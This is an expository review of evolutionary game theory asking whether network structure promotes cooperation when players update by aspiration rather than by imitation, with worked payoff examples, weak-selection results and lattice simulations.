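# Does network structure promote cooperation when agents update by aspiration?

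## What aspiration updating and network reciprocity are

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread in a population whose members play a game with one another, collect payoffs and sometimes revise what they do. One of its oldest problems is explaining cooperation, which lowers an individual's own payoff but benefits others. Cooperation dies out in many models, but network reciprocity can sustain it. When players on a fixed network meet only their neighbours, cooperators can survive in conditions that would eliminate them if everyone met everyone. Most of the evidence for this comes from models in which players copy neighbours who earn more.

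Under aspiration dynamics, a player compares its own payoff with the payoff it considers satisfactory, called its aspiration level (α). The further its payoff falls below α, the more likely it is to change its action. Other players' payoffs have no effect. Researchers disagree about whether networks still help cooperators under this kind of updating, and much of the disagreement depends on details of the games and the rules.

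### The games

Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators each receive R, the reward, and two defectors each receive P, the punishment. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff, and the defector gets T, the temptation. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, a review of the field, use R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1. With these values, a player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so defection is the better choice either way. Yet two defectors get 1 each, while two cooperators get 3 each.

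Most work on networks uses one of two simpler versions. In the donation game, a cooperator gives up c so that its partner gains b, with b larger than c, so R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0. In the weak prisoner's dilemma, R = 1, S = P = 0, and T is usually between 1 and 2. It is called weak because a player facing a defector gets zero whether it cooperates or defects.

Fu, Nowak and Hauert (2010), in *Invasion and expansion of cooperators in lattice populations*, point out that the weak version is the borderline between the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift, and each would rather let the other shovel but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. S is therefore larger than P, and the best reply to either action is the opposite action.

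| Game | R | S | T | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Donation game, b = 3 and c = 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| Weak prisoner's dilemma, T = 1.55 | 1 | 0 | 1.55 | 0 |
| Snowdrift game | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

### Populations with and without a network

On a network, each player occupies a node, and links show who plays with whom. A player normally uses the same action against all its neighbours and then adds up or averages what it earns. A common network is the square lattice, a grid on which everyone has four neighbours, or eight if diagonals count.

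The baseline is a well-mixed population, in which everyone plays with everyone else. Roca and colleagues represent it as a complete network, with a link between every pair. Take the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, in a large well-mixed population where a fraction x cooperates. A cooperator earns 3x − 1 on average and a defector 3x. The defector always earns 1 more, so any rule that spreads the behaviour of high earners drives cooperation out. In the snowdrift game, with the payoffs in the table, a cooperator earns 2x + 1 and a defector 5x. These are equal at x = 1/3, so a third of the population goes on cooperating even without a network. A network therefore helps or hurts cooperation only relative to the level in the well-mixed population, which need not be zero.

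### How copying protects cooperators on a lattice

Imitation comes in several forms. Under "follow the best", a player copies the action of the neighbour who earned most, if that neighbour earned more than the player did. Under the Fermi rule, a player picks one neighbour at random and copies its action with probability 1/(1 + exp[β(own payoff − neighbour's payoff)]), where exp[z] is e (about 2.718) raised to the power z. The selection intensity β sets how strongly the payoff difference affects the choice.

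Martin Nowak and Robert May published the classic demonstration of network reciprocity in 1992. They placed players of the weak prisoner's dilemma on a lattice, had each one copy its highest-scoring neighbour, and found that cooperators survived at values of T for which a well-mixed population ends in full defection. The arithmetic can be done by hand, and Nowak (2006) works through it in *Evolutionary Dynamics* for a lattice with eight neighbours.

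A lone cooperator among defectors earns 0, while each defector next to it earns T, so the cooperator switches to defection at once. In a three-by-three block of cooperators with T = 1.55, the centre cooperator has eight cooperating neighbours and earns 8. The cooperators in the middle of each side earn 5, and those at the corners earn 3. Outside the block, the best-placed defectors touch three cooperators and earn 3 × 1.55 = 4.65.

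A corner cooperator earns 3, less than a defector it can see, but it keeps cooperating because it copies the centre, which earns 8. The defectors along each side see a cooperator earning 5 and a best defector earning 4.65, so they switch to cooperating, and the block gains twelve cooperators in one round. Only the four defectors that touch the block at a diagonal keep defecting, because the best cooperator they can see earns 3 and the best defector earns 3.1.

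Nowak gives the general thresholds. The block of cooperators grows in every direction when T is below 3/2, grows only along its sides when T is between 3/2 and 5/3, stays the same size between 5/3 and 8/3, and vanishes in two rounds above 8/3. Blocks of defectors can keep growing once T exceeds 8/5. Between 8/5 and 5/3, both kinds of block keep expanding and breaking up, and from most starting positions the share of cooperators settles near 30 percent.

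The cooperator at the corner is exploited and earns little. It keeps cooperating, and so the border holds, only because it can see that its neighbour further in earns a lot.

The effect also depends on the network's shape. Roca and colleagues found that lattices with four neighbours per player, where no two of a player's neighbours are neighbours of each other, promoted cooperation little more than random networks with the same number of links per player. Lattices with eight neighbours promoted it much more under follow-the-best. However, in 2004 Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported that a lattice often lowers cooperation in the snowdrift game, where a player does best by differing from its neighbours and compact clusters fail to form.

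Part of that contrast came from the copying rule. Nowak and May had used follow-the-best, while Hauert and Doebeli had used a rule in which the chance of copying rises in proportion to the payoff gap. Roca and colleagues ran both games under both rules and found much the same pattern in each game. The lattice helped cooperation at low T, but stopped helping or did harm at high T. This change came near T = 1.7 under follow-the-best and near T = 1.15 under proportional copying. The effect of a network therefore depends on the update rule even among rules based on copying success, which is a good reason not to assume that the effect carries over to players who copy nobody.

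### The aspiration rule

The standard rule on a network, as Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in structured populations*, set it out, runs as follows. Chance picks one player (in some other models everyone revises at once). That player plays with all its neighbours and averages its payoffs. It subtracts its aspiration level α from the result. It then switches to the other action with probability

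1/(1 + exp[β(payoff − α)])

and otherwise keeps the action it has. Then chance picks another player. Zhou and colleagues also allow other formulas, and different ones for different players, so long as more satisfaction always means less switching.

In *Aspiration Dynamics of Multi-player Games in Finite Populations*, Du, Wu and colleagues (2014) studied the same formula in well-mixed populations and noted its similarity to the Fermi rule. The two expressions are identical if α replaces the neighbour's payoff in the Fermi rule. However, an imitator copies the neighbour's action, while a player updating by aspiration switches to the action it was not using.

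Suppose the aspiration level is α = 0.5 in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and consider two cooperators with four neighbours each. The first has three cooperating neighbours, so its average payoff is (2 + 2 + 2 − 1)/4 = 1.25, which is 0.75 above its aspiration. The second has one cooperating neighbour, so its average payoff is (2 − 1 − 1 − 1)/4 = −0.25, which is 0.75 below its aspiration.

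| Selection intensity β | Satisfied player switches | Dissatisfied player switches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48.1% | 51.9% |
| 1 | 32.1% | 67.9% |
| 10 | 0.06% | 99.94% |

At β = 0.1 the two players behave almost alike, each switching actions with probability close to one half. At β = 10 whether a player switches depends almost entirely on whether it is satisfied. If all players switched with probability one half, each action would have a long-run share of one half in any game, and Du and colleagues start their analysis of small β from this case. A prisoner's dilemma under aspiration dynamics can therefore show a good deal of cooperation simply because the players hardly respond to their payoffs.

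Unlike imitation, aspiration updating gives a dissatisfied player no evidence that the other action would do better. The player knows only that its current action has earned less than it aspired to, so a defector doing poorly among other defectors will switch to cooperation even though cooperation would earn a lower payoff there.

### What each rule needs to know, and what it can bring back

An imitator has to know what a neighbour did and earned, while an aspiring player needs only its own payoff and aspiration level α. Zhou and colleagues suggest that copying is a useful shortcut for people unsure of the consequences of their choices, and that self-evaluation works better when information about others is missing, unreliable or hard to collect.

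A second difference is that aspiration updating can bring back an action that has died out, which imitation cannot do unless the modeller adds random mutation. Suppose everyone defects in the same donation game, so everyone earns 0. Imitators have only defectors to copy, so full defection is an absorbing state, one that the population cannot leave. Under aspiration updating, a defector with α = 0.5 earns 0.5 less than it aspires to, and it switches to cooperation with probability 62 percent at β = 1 and 99 percent at β = 10. Even with an aspiration of −0.5, which a payoff of 0 exceeds, it would switch 38 percent of the time at β = 1. Full defection is absorbing under aspiration updating only when there is no noise (β infinitely large) and a payoff of 0 satisfies everyone.

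Researchers call an update rule innovative if it can bring back an action that nobody currently uses. Aspiration dynamics is innovative, unlike pure imitation, so defection can return even when everyone cooperates. In that case each player earns 2, which is 1.5 above the aspiration of 0.5, but at β = 1 a player picked to revise still switches to defection 18 percent of the time. Because the population never settles, theorists calculate the average share of cooperators over a very long run.

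Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *The Cooperation Ceiling*, make the distinction more precise for well-mixed populations whose members may differ in what they contribute and earn. They call rules that use other players' payoffs extrinsic and rules that use only one's own situation intrinsic. They prove that if every defector earns more than every cooperator in every mixed state, the standard copying rules with unbiased mutation cannot keep the average share of cooperators above one half. Aspiration dynamics can exceed that ceiling, and sometimes do in their public goods game, where all players share a common pot of contributions. These results involve no network, so an author who finds plenty of cooperation among aspiring players on a lattice has to ask how much of it the rule would have produced anyway.

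### Where aspiration rules came from

The idea is older than its use on networks. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon proposed that creatures with limited knowledge and computing power accept an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. He called this satisficing. *How the threat of losses makes people explore more* recounts his example of a simple organism that searches for food while its energy is below a certain level and rests once it is above.

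In repeated games, the same idea became win-stay, lose-shift, in which a player repeats their last move if its payoff was at least their aspiration level and otherwise switches. This is the aspiration rule with β infinitely large. In the donation game above, with α = 0.5, two players who follow it reach mutual cooperation from any start within two rounds. If both defect, both are dissatisfied and switch to cooperation. If only one defects, the cooperator switches, so both defect, and in the next round both switch to cooperation. Once both cooperate, each gets a payoff of 2 and keeps cooperating.

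It works only because α lies between P and R. An aspiration of −0.5 would leave two defectors satisfied forever, and one of 2.5 would leave two cooperators dissatisfied. In *The Efficiency of Adapting Aspiration Levels* (1998, published as a journal article in 1999), Posch, Pichler and Sigmund asked whether players whose aspirations change through learning or selection would reach good outcomes. They concluded that, for a large variety of two-player interactions, rules based only on a player's own payoff "cannot suffice".

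Posch (2001), in *Win Stay, Lose Shift or Imitation*, studied a large population with random pairings in which players took their aspiration from someone else's latest payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, everyone ended up cooperating if the aspiration came from the current opponent, and defecting if it came from a randomly chosen third party, whether dissatisfied players switched or imitated. Because these players look at what others earn, they fall outside aspiration dynamics in the strict sense, but the result is an early sign that the source of the aspiration can matter more than whether players switch or imitate.

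In a parallel line of work from psychology, Michael Macy and Andreas Flache built a model in 2002 on the learning theory of Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller. *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts, 2008) later replicated the model. Each player has a probability of cooperating. A payoff above the player's aspiration level raises the probability of the action that produced it, and a payoff below lowers it. Players use no information about each other. Unlike the rule above, this one has memory, because the effects of successive good or bad outcomes build up in the probability.

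A network is much harder to analyse than a pair of players. With α = 0.5, a defector with a single cooperator among its four neighbours averages 0.75 and is satisfied, so one exploited neighbour can be enough to keep it defecting. It is hard to predict whether the network makes this more or less common, and the published results conflict. Zhou and colleagues proved that, when β is very small, the network does not affect which of the two actions is more common. The simulations in *Win-Stay-Lose-Learn Promotes Cooperation in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game* produced almost complete cooperation on a network at intermediate aspiration levels, but they used a hybrid rule in which dissatisfied players copy a neighbour. *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, which uses the Bush–Mosteller model, reports that a network promotes cooperation if and only if b/c is large relative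 to the number of neighbours. Other simulations have found fewer cooperators on a network than in a well-mixed population.

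## The case that network structure makes no difference

When β is very small, the network does not affect which action aspiring players use more often. In *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2021) proved that cooperation is more common in the long run if R + S > T + P, and defection if R + S < T + P. The proof covers every weighted network, meaning one whose links can differ in how often the two players meet, provided that everyone has at least one neighbour and nobody plays against themselves. This includes the well-mixed population. Players may also differ in their aspiration levels and switching formulas.

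A cooperator earns R + S from one cooperating and one defecting partner, and a defector earns T + P from the same two partners. The action with the higher total therefore pays more against someone who is equally likely to do either. Game theorists call that action risk-dominant in coordination games, where the best reply to either action is the same action. If R = 5.5, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, mutual cooperation pays each player 5.5, mutual defection pays each player 1, and neither player gains by switching alone from either outcome. But T + P is 6 and R + S is 5.5, so defection is more common at small β, both on a lattice and in a well-mixed population.

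In a prisoner's dilemma, T is larger than R and P is larger than S, so the condition for cooperation, R + S > T + P, can never hold. So under weak selection, no network can make cooperators the majority in this game if everyone follows the standard aspiration rule.

### Why the network drops out

At β = 0 players ignore their payoffs and flip coins independently, so in the long run each player cooperates half the time. Its neighbours cooperate half the time whether it is cooperating or defecting.

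Now let β rise slightly above zero. Half of a player's neighbours cooperate on average, so a cooperator earns (R + S)/2 and a defector (T + P)/2. For small β the switching formula is almost a straight line with slope 1/4, which gives these probabilities:

- a cooperator switches with probability 1/2 − (β/4)[(R + S)/2 − α];
- a defector switches with probability 1/2 − (β/4)[(T + P)/2 − α].

Over a long run a player must leave cooperation as often as it returns to it. If x is the share of time it spends cooperating, then x times the cooperator's probability of switching equals 1 − x times the defector's. Solving for x and dropping terms in β² and higher gives

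share of cooperators ≈ 1/2 + (β/16)(R + S − T − P).

The aspiration level α cancels out because raising it makes cooperators and defectors more likely to switch by the same amount. Du and colleagues found this earlier in well-mixed populations, where α affects the share of cooperators only through terms of order β² and higher.

For the four games introduced earlier, the formula gives the following shares at β = 0.1.

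| Game | R + S | T + P | Share of cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 6 | 48.1% |
| Donation game, b = 3 and c = 1 | 1 | 3 | 48.8% |
| Weak prisoner's dilemma, T = 1.55 | 1 | 1.55 | 49.7% |
| Snowdrift game | 4 | 5 | 49.4% |

In the donation game R + S − T − P is (b − c) − c − b, or −2c, so the share of cooperators is 1/2 − βc/8. Lim and Wittek (2018), in *Satisfied-defect, unsatisfied-cooperate*, reached the same expression for an infinite well-mixed population by setting the flow of players into cooperation equal to the flow out of it. They fixed b at 1, but the share does not depend on b, because a player's neighbours help it just as often when it defects as when it cooperates. The benefit therefore raises both payoffs equally, while only cooperators lose c.

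When β is above zero, the network can affect cooperation because payoffs make neighbours' actions depend on one another. For example, a defector surrounded by cooperators earns a lot and is more likely to keep defecting. But the effect of this dependence on the share of cooperators is only of size β², which is too small to appear in the formula. The dependence is itself of size β, and it can affect switching only through payoffs, which the rule multiplies by β again.

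To turn this reasoning into a proof, Zhou and colleagues had to deal with the whole population at once, and a population of N players has 2^N possible states, more than a million for 20 players. Because players are independent at β = 0, their 2018 preprint replaces this large process with N two-state processes, one for each player. A player cooperating now is more likely than not to be cooperating a little later. Under the standard formula, the excess of that probability over one half shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/N at every step, and the player's current strategy has no effect on its neighbours' later strategies. Summing these excesses over all players gives an exact first-order result on any network. If players use other switching formulas, the 1/16 becomes one eighth of the average ratio of a formula's slope at zero to its value there. The slope and the value are both positive for every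 permitted formula, so the sign of the effect stays the same.

### Simulations near coin-flipping

Three of the four researchers had proved a narrower version in 2015, hoping to explain experiments in which people cooperated no more on a network than in a well-mixed group. That proof covered only regular networks, in which everyone has the same number of neighbours, and used an approximation that tracks pairs of linked players. To study other shapes, they simulated eight or nine players in a well-mixed group, on a ring, on a small lattice, on a star (one hub linked to everyone else) and on a random network, with β = 0.01. They held R at 1 and P at 0 and varied S and T. In each case, the border between a majority of cooperators and a majority of defectors was T = 1 + S, where the two sides of the inequality are equal. Random networks of 10, 50 and 100 players gave the same border.

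In 2021, Zhou and colleagues ran larger simulations, with 1,000 players averaging six neighbours each, an aspiration level of 2 and, again, β = 0.01. They compared regular, random and scale-free networks; in a scale-free network, a few players have very many links and most have few. On each network they tried three ways of weighting the links: all equal, drawn evenly from 1 to 10, and drawn from a distribution in which a few links are much heavier than the others. With S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, the formula gives a turning point of R = 6 for all nine combinations, and the simulated shares matched it.

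The effects in these runs are very small. At β = 0.01, raising R by one unit raises the predicted share of cooperators by about 0.06 percentage points, and the ordinary prisoner's dilemma with R = 3 has 49.8 percent cooperators. If 1,000 players chose by flipping coins, chance alone would move the share by about 1.6 points from moment to moment. Each data point therefore averages ten million steps in each of 200 runs. The simulations are good evidence that the first-order formula is right on irregular networks, but they could not have detected a network effect that appears only when payoffs matter more.

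### Why copying gives a different answer

Theorists compare update rules at weak selection with a number called the structure coefficient, σ. Tarnita, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2009), in *Strategy selection in structured populations*, introduced it for models in which players copy others and occasionally mutate. They proved that, for almost any network and update rule, cooperation is more common than defection when

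σR + S > T + σP.

The value of σ depends on the network, the update rule, the population size and the mutation rate, but not on the payoffs. The proof assumes that the probabilities of change vary smoothly with payoffs, which makes the condition a weighted sum of R, S, T and P. It also assumes that the update rule distinguishes the two actions only by their payoffs. Swapping the names of the actions therefore leaves the condition unchanged, so R and P carry equal weight, as do S and T. The only remaining parameter is σ, the ratio of those two weights. A third assumption determines the direction of the inequality.

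When σ is above 1, payoffs between players using the same strategy count for more than payoffs between players using different strategies, as they would if players tended to meet others using their own strategy. Under aspiration dynamics, σ equals 1 on every network and for every population size.

The usual contrast is with death-birth updating. One player, picked at random, gives up its action and takes over the action of a neighbour, with better-earning neighbours more likely to serve as the model. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, note that the rule describes social learning as well as literal death and birth. For a large population on a regular network with k neighbours each, and with rare mutation, σ = (k + 1)/(k − 1). In the donation game the condition becomes σ(b − c) − c > b, which rearranges to

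b/c > (σ + 1)/(σ − 1) = k.

*A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs and social networks*, by Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, introduced the best-known result on weak selection on networks. For selection to favour cooperation, the ratio of benefit to cost has to exceed the number of neighbours.

The rule follows from how the neighbours are arranged. Suppose a player about to revise its strategy has one neighbour who cooperates and another who defects, each with k − 1 links to other players. Copying makes nearby players alike even when payoffs hardly matter, and on a large regular network the cooperating neighbour has, on average, one more cooperator among those k − 1 others than the defecting neighbour has. That extra cooperator adds b to its payoff, but cooperating lowers its payoff by c on each of its k links. It therefore has a higher payoff than the defector, and is more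 likely to be copied, if b > ck.

Under aspiration dynamics, players choose at random and independently of one another, so they do not come to resemble their neighbours. Cooperators and defectors therefore have the same number of cooperating neighbours on average, and a cooperator earns c less on every link. The next table applies both rules to a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, so that R = 4, S = −1, T = 5 and P = 0.

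| Rule and network | σ | σR + S | T + σP | More common action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death-birth, 2 neighbours | 3 | 11 | 5 | Cooperation |
| Death-birth, 4 neighbours | 5/3 | 5.67 | 5 | Cooperation |
| Death-birth, 8 neighbours | 9/7 | 4.14 | 5 | Defection |
| Aspiration, any network | 1 | 3 | 5 | Defection |

Networks also fail to promote cooperation at weak selection under several rules based on others' payoffs, so their effect does not depend simply on whether players copy others or evaluate themselves. Under birth-death updating, a player chosen from the whole population in proportion to its success passes its action to a random neighbour. Nowak and colleagues report that σ is 1 for this rule on any regular network when the population is large. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* extends the result to weighted networks in which every player has the same total link weight. There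 σ is (N − 2)/N, as in a well-mixed population of N players, and cooperation is never favoured in the donation game.

The Fermi rule is a pairwise comparison rule. For rules of this kind, Zhou and colleagues calculated that the benefit-to-cost ratio needed for cooperation on an arbitrary weighted network is negative, so no positive benefit is large enough. Aspiration dynamics are unusual because σ is the same for all networks and population sizes, whereas under imitation rules it generally changes with at least one of them. But some imitation rules also give cooperation no boost.

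### Mixed populations and larger groups

People differ in how much they want and how they react to disappointment. When players update by imitation, these differences can change which action wins. In *Individualised aspiration dynamics*, Wu and Zhou (2018) asked whether the same is true when players update by aspiration and each has its own aspiration level.

They prove that network structure does not promote cooperation on regular networks. At weak selection, whether cooperation is more common than defection depends on a weighted sum of the payoffs and the players' aspirations. If every payoff is zero, cooperation and defection differ only in name, so neither can be more common, whatever the players aspire to. The aspiration terms must therefore add up to zero for every set of aspirations. This is true only if each aspiration has a weight of zero. Because the weights do not depend on the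 payoffs, the aspirations drop out of the condition for every other game too.

The 2021 result extends to irregular networks and to players who use different switching formulas. Zhou and colleagues checked it on all 112 connected networks of six players, again with S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1. For each network they calculated the value of R at which cooperation overtakes defection, once with everyone using the same formula and once with six different formulas. Under aspiration dynamics the two values matched on every network. Under pairwise comparison they differed, even when only one of the six players used a different formula. *Simple property of heterogeneous aspiration dynamics* (2018) helps explain why mixing formulas does not change this value under aspiration dynamics. At weak selection, the share of each action in a population with two switching formulas is a weighted average of the shares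 that each formula would produce alone.

Games with more than two players do separate aspiration from imitation, even without a network. Write a₀, a₁ and a₂ for what a player using action A earns in a three-player game when none, one or two of its partners also use A, and b₀, b₁ and b₂ for what a player using action B earns from the same partners. If the partners flip coins, the chances of meeting none, one or two A-players are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Du and colleagues accordingly found that in a well-mixed population aspiration dynamics favour A when

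a₀ + 2a₁ + a₂ > b₀ + 2b₁ + b₂.

In three-player games, the condition for pairwise comparison weights all payoffs equally, while the condition for aspiration dynamics counts a₁ and b₁ twice. The weights are equal under pairwise comparison because an invading action has to pass through every mixture of the two actions to take over, and each mixture counts equally. Wu and Zhou's test game has a₁ = 2, a₂ = 1, b₀ = 4, b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 1, with a₀ free. Aspiration dynamics favour A when a₀ is above 2, while pairwise comparison favours A only when a₀ is above 3. At a₀ = 2.5, aspiration dynamics therefore favour A and pairwise comparison favours B. In two-player games, both conditions weight the payoffs equally, so both kinds of rule favour the same action.

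Wu and Zhou proved that the weights 1, 2 and 1 also hold on regular networks. They then estimated the weights by simulating 100 players with differing aspirations on a ring and in a well-mixed population, with three sets of random aspirations for each. Every estimate was within 4 percent of the theoretical value. They also ran the test game on regular, random and scale-free networks of 1,000 players, either giving everyone the same aspiration or drawing aspirations from one of three very different distributions, and A overtook B near a₀ = 2 in every case.

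### When the two actions have different standards

All of these results assume that a player judges cooperation and defection by the same standard. If cooperators aspire to α_C and defectors to α_D, the cancellation of α fails. Zhou and colleagues showed that cooperation is then more common when

R + S > T + P − 2(α_D − α_C).

In the donation game this condition reduces to α_D − α_C > c, so cooperators are more common than defectors if defectors' aspiration exceeds cooperators' by more than c. With c = 1, α_C = 0 and α_D = 1.5, the first-order share of cooperators at β = 0.1 is 50.6 percent. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, the gap in aspirations must exceed 1.5. Defectors still earn more than cooperators, but they fall further short of their aspirations and so switch strategies more often.

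The network is still irrelevant here, and so is b. The result depends instead on the assumption that people aspire to a higher payoff from defection than from cooperation, so it is only as persuasive as the reason for believing that. The theorem takes this gap as given, but one could argue that someone who defects hopes to exploit a partner and therefore expects a high payoff.

Lim and Wittek broke the symmetry in another way. In their rule, satisfied players tend to defect and dissatisfied players tend to cooperate, regardless of what they did before. They reason that a satisfied cooperator could save the cost of cooperating and still meet its aspiration. Under this rule, α no longer cancels. With b = 1, cooperation is the more common action at weak selection when α is above (1 − c)/2, the average payoff among players who flip coins. Higher aspirations favor cooperation because they leave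 more players dissatisfied. Lim and Wittek studied only well-mixed populations, but their players also flip independent coins at β = 0, so the argument that removes the network from the standard rule should apply to theirs as well.

### How far the result reaches

The theorem concerns which action is more common, and a network can have a large effect on cooperation without changing that. If a lattice raised the share of cooperators from 10 to 40 percent, defection would still be more common. The 2015 simulations included some runs with larger β on networks of eight players, and the same action remained more common, but the ranking alone does not rule out such a difference in the level of cooperation.

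The first-order formula also predicts the level of cooperation, and with averaged payoffs it predicts the same level on every network. With accumulated payoffs, well-connected players respond more strongly, so the level varies with the network, but the favored strategy does not. The formula holds only when agents choose almost at random. With c = 1, it puts the share of cooperators in the donation game at 37.5 percent for β = 1 and at an impossible −75 percent for β = 10. Lim and Wittek compared it with the exact equilibrium of a well-mixed population and found that it works for weak selection and breaks down for strong selection. Network effects of size β² are negligible when β is 0.01, but the proof does not limit them when β is 1 or 10.

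Wu and Zhou show that, for many switching formulas, the theorem holds if β is much smaller than a bound that shrinks as the largest aspiration or the largest payoff grows. A few players with very high aspirations therefore lower the bound for the whole population. Wu and Zhou also describe a population in which, at large β, the winning action depends on how many players start with each action.

Copying rules give another reason not to extend the result to low noise. Under pairwise comparison at weak selection, no network makes cooperation the more common action in the donation game. But in simulations by Roca and colleagues, a lattice did help cooperators at low T under proportional copying, which also compares two players but lets payoffs strongly affect the choice. If a network can help imitators far from β = 0 but not near it, the same could be true of players who update by aspiration.

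Defenders of weak selection can reply that people may behave this way. Zhou and colleagues suggest that players may have no clear preference between the actions, or may be unsure what they earned or what they should aspire to. Du and colleagues cite experiments in which people seemed to adjust their behaviour only weakly to payoffs. But with β that small, the share of cooperators has to be close to one half however costly cooperation is.

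## The case that a network and a suitable aspiration level raise cooperation

The theorem doesn't cover cases where payoffs strongly affect switching, and in those cases several simulations have produced networks full of cooperators. In an early example, *Promotion of cooperation induced by appropriate payoff aspirations in a small-world networked game* (Xiaojie Chen and Long Wang, *Physical Review E*, 2008), cooperation peaked at an intermediate aspiration level.

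Chen and Wang studied the weak prisoner's dilemma on Newman–Watts networks, which are rings of players linked to others nearby, with random links added as shortcuts. *复杂网络上的博弈* (吴, 荣 and 王, 2008), a Chinese review of games on networks, sets out the update rule. This rule is the standard aspiration rule, except that a player with k neighbours compares its total payoff with kα, so α is the aspiration per neighbour.

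When α is low, players are easily satisfied and seldom change their initial action. When α is high, cooperators and defectors switch actions simultaneously every round, which Chen and Wang called a ping-pong effect. At intermediate α, cooperation can rise, and *Win-Stay-Lose-Learn Promotes Cooperation in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game* reports that Chen and Wang saw this at small values of T.

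Wu and Rong (2014), in *Boosting cooperation by involving extortion in spatial Prisoner's dilemma*, ran the same rule on a square lattice of 201 by 201 players, with β = 10 and half the players cooperating at the start. All players updated their strategies simultaneously, as in Chen and Wang's study. In a donation game with b = 1.1 and c = 0.1, cooperators took over the whole lattice at the best aspiration levels. At very low α, and at α well above 1, the share of cooperators stayed near one half.

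### How a block of defectors can turn cooperative

Wu and Rong attribute the peak to the way clusters behave. Suppose α = 0.5, which gives each player on the lattice a target of 2. A defector surrounded by defectors earns 0 and almost certainly switches. If everyone revises at once, its neighbours switch too. In the next round, the players inside the new block of cooperators earn 4 each, twice their target, so they keep cooperating. Two win-stay, lose-shift players reach cooperation in the same way, but here a whole neighbourhood does so together.

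Cooperation can also hold at the edges of the block. A cooperator on a straight edge has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3 − 0.1 = 2.9, which satisfies it, so it keeps cooperating. The defector facing it has one cooperating neighbour, earns 1.1 and is likely to switch, without copying anyone. The best argument for a network effect among players who evaluate only their own payoffs is that a network lets cooperators meet mostly cooperators, and with a suitable α the higher payoffs satisfy them.

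The argument holds only if α is below R, which is 1 here. If α is 2 instead, the target is 8, and even a defector with four cooperating neighbours earns only 4.4. Everyone then switches in nearly every round, so the lattice alternates between one pattern and the same pattern with cooperators and defectors swapped. If 70 percent cooperate in one round, 30 percent do in the next, and the average over time is one half.

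Gao, Wang and Wang (2007), in *Self-questioning games and ping-pong effect in the BA network*, had already found such an alternation under a related rule. Their players compare what they earned with what the other action would have earned against the same neighbours. In a region of defectors playing the weak prisoner's dilemma, both actions earn 0, so about half the players switch by chance. Everyone then has some cooperating neighbours, so defection pays more and nearly everyone defects again. On scale-free networks with T = 1.5 and an average of about 20 links each, the share of cooperators alternated between 0 and one half. The average over time is 25 percent, which readers could mistake for a stable minority of cooperators if a graph shows only averages.

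### Rules in which dissatisfied players copy

Models that combine aspirations with copying produce much larger and more robust gains in cooperation. Papers often cite them alongside Chen and Wang because all are described with the word "aspiration", but the players follow different update rules.

| Model | What the player does | Whose payoffs it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and Wang | Compares its payoff with its aspiration; if dissatisfied, probably switches to the other action | Its own |
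| Win-stay-lose-learn | Stays if satisfied; if not, picks a random neighbour and probably copies it if it earned more | Its own and that neighbour's |
| Perc and Wang | Picks a neighbour, in some players with a preference for high earners, and probably copies it if it earned more | Its own and its neighbours' |
| Kroumi | Decides by its own satisfaction whether to revise; if it revises, copies a neighbour, more often a successful one | Its own and its neighbours' |

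In *Win-Stay-Lose-Learn Promotes Cooperation in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, players on a square lattice play the weak prisoner's dilemma, each with a target payoff of 4α. A player that reaches its target always keeps its action. One that falls short picks a random neighbour and copies its action with the Fermi probability at β = 10. Half the players cooperate at the start.

| Aspiration per neighbour | Share of cooperators | Range of T |
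|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | any |
| 0.2 | 47% | any |
| 0.4 | 70% | up to 1.6 |
| 0.6 | nearly 100% | up to 1.2 |
| 0.8 | almost none | just above 1 |
| 2.0 | almost none | above 1.05 |

At α = 0, everyone is satisfied and no one changes strategy. At α = 0.2, the target payoff is 0.8, so a cooperator with at least one cooperating neighbour earns at least 1 and keeps cooperating. Only cooperators with four defecting neighbours switch to defection. When half the players, chosen at random, start as cooperators, these isolated cooperators make up (1/2)⁵ of all players, or about 3 percent, which accounts for the drop in cooperation from 50 to 47 percent. At α = 2, no one can be satisfied, so everyone copies all the time and this becomes the ordinary imitation model.

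The limits on T are the values at which defectors become satisfied. With α = 0.4 the target is 1.6, which a defector with one cooperating neighbour reaches once T is 1.6. With α = 0.6 the target is 2.4, which a defector with two cooperating neighbours reaches once T is 1.2. Below these values, such defectors are dissatisfied, compare themselves with their neighbours, and find cooperators who earn more.

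The process is easier to see when the lattice starts with a single two-by-two block of cooperators surrounded by defectors. Each cooperator in the block earns 2, and each defector next to it earns T. If 4α lies between T and 2, the cooperators are satisfied and don't consider copying the defectors, while the defectors are dissatisfied and copy the cooperators. The block spreads until cooperators dominate the lattice. If 4α is T or less, the defectors are satisfied as well and the pattern stops changing. If 4α is above 2, the cooperators start copying defectors and disappear. A lone cooperator disappears at any α above 0.

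Win-stay-lose-learn removes a weakness in the Nowak–May mechanism, where an exploited cooperator at the corner of a block kept cooperating only because a cooperator further inside the block earned more. Under win-stay-lose-learn, the corner player keeps cooperating because its own payoff meets its aspiration. The results were the same whether players revised their strategies in random order or all at once.

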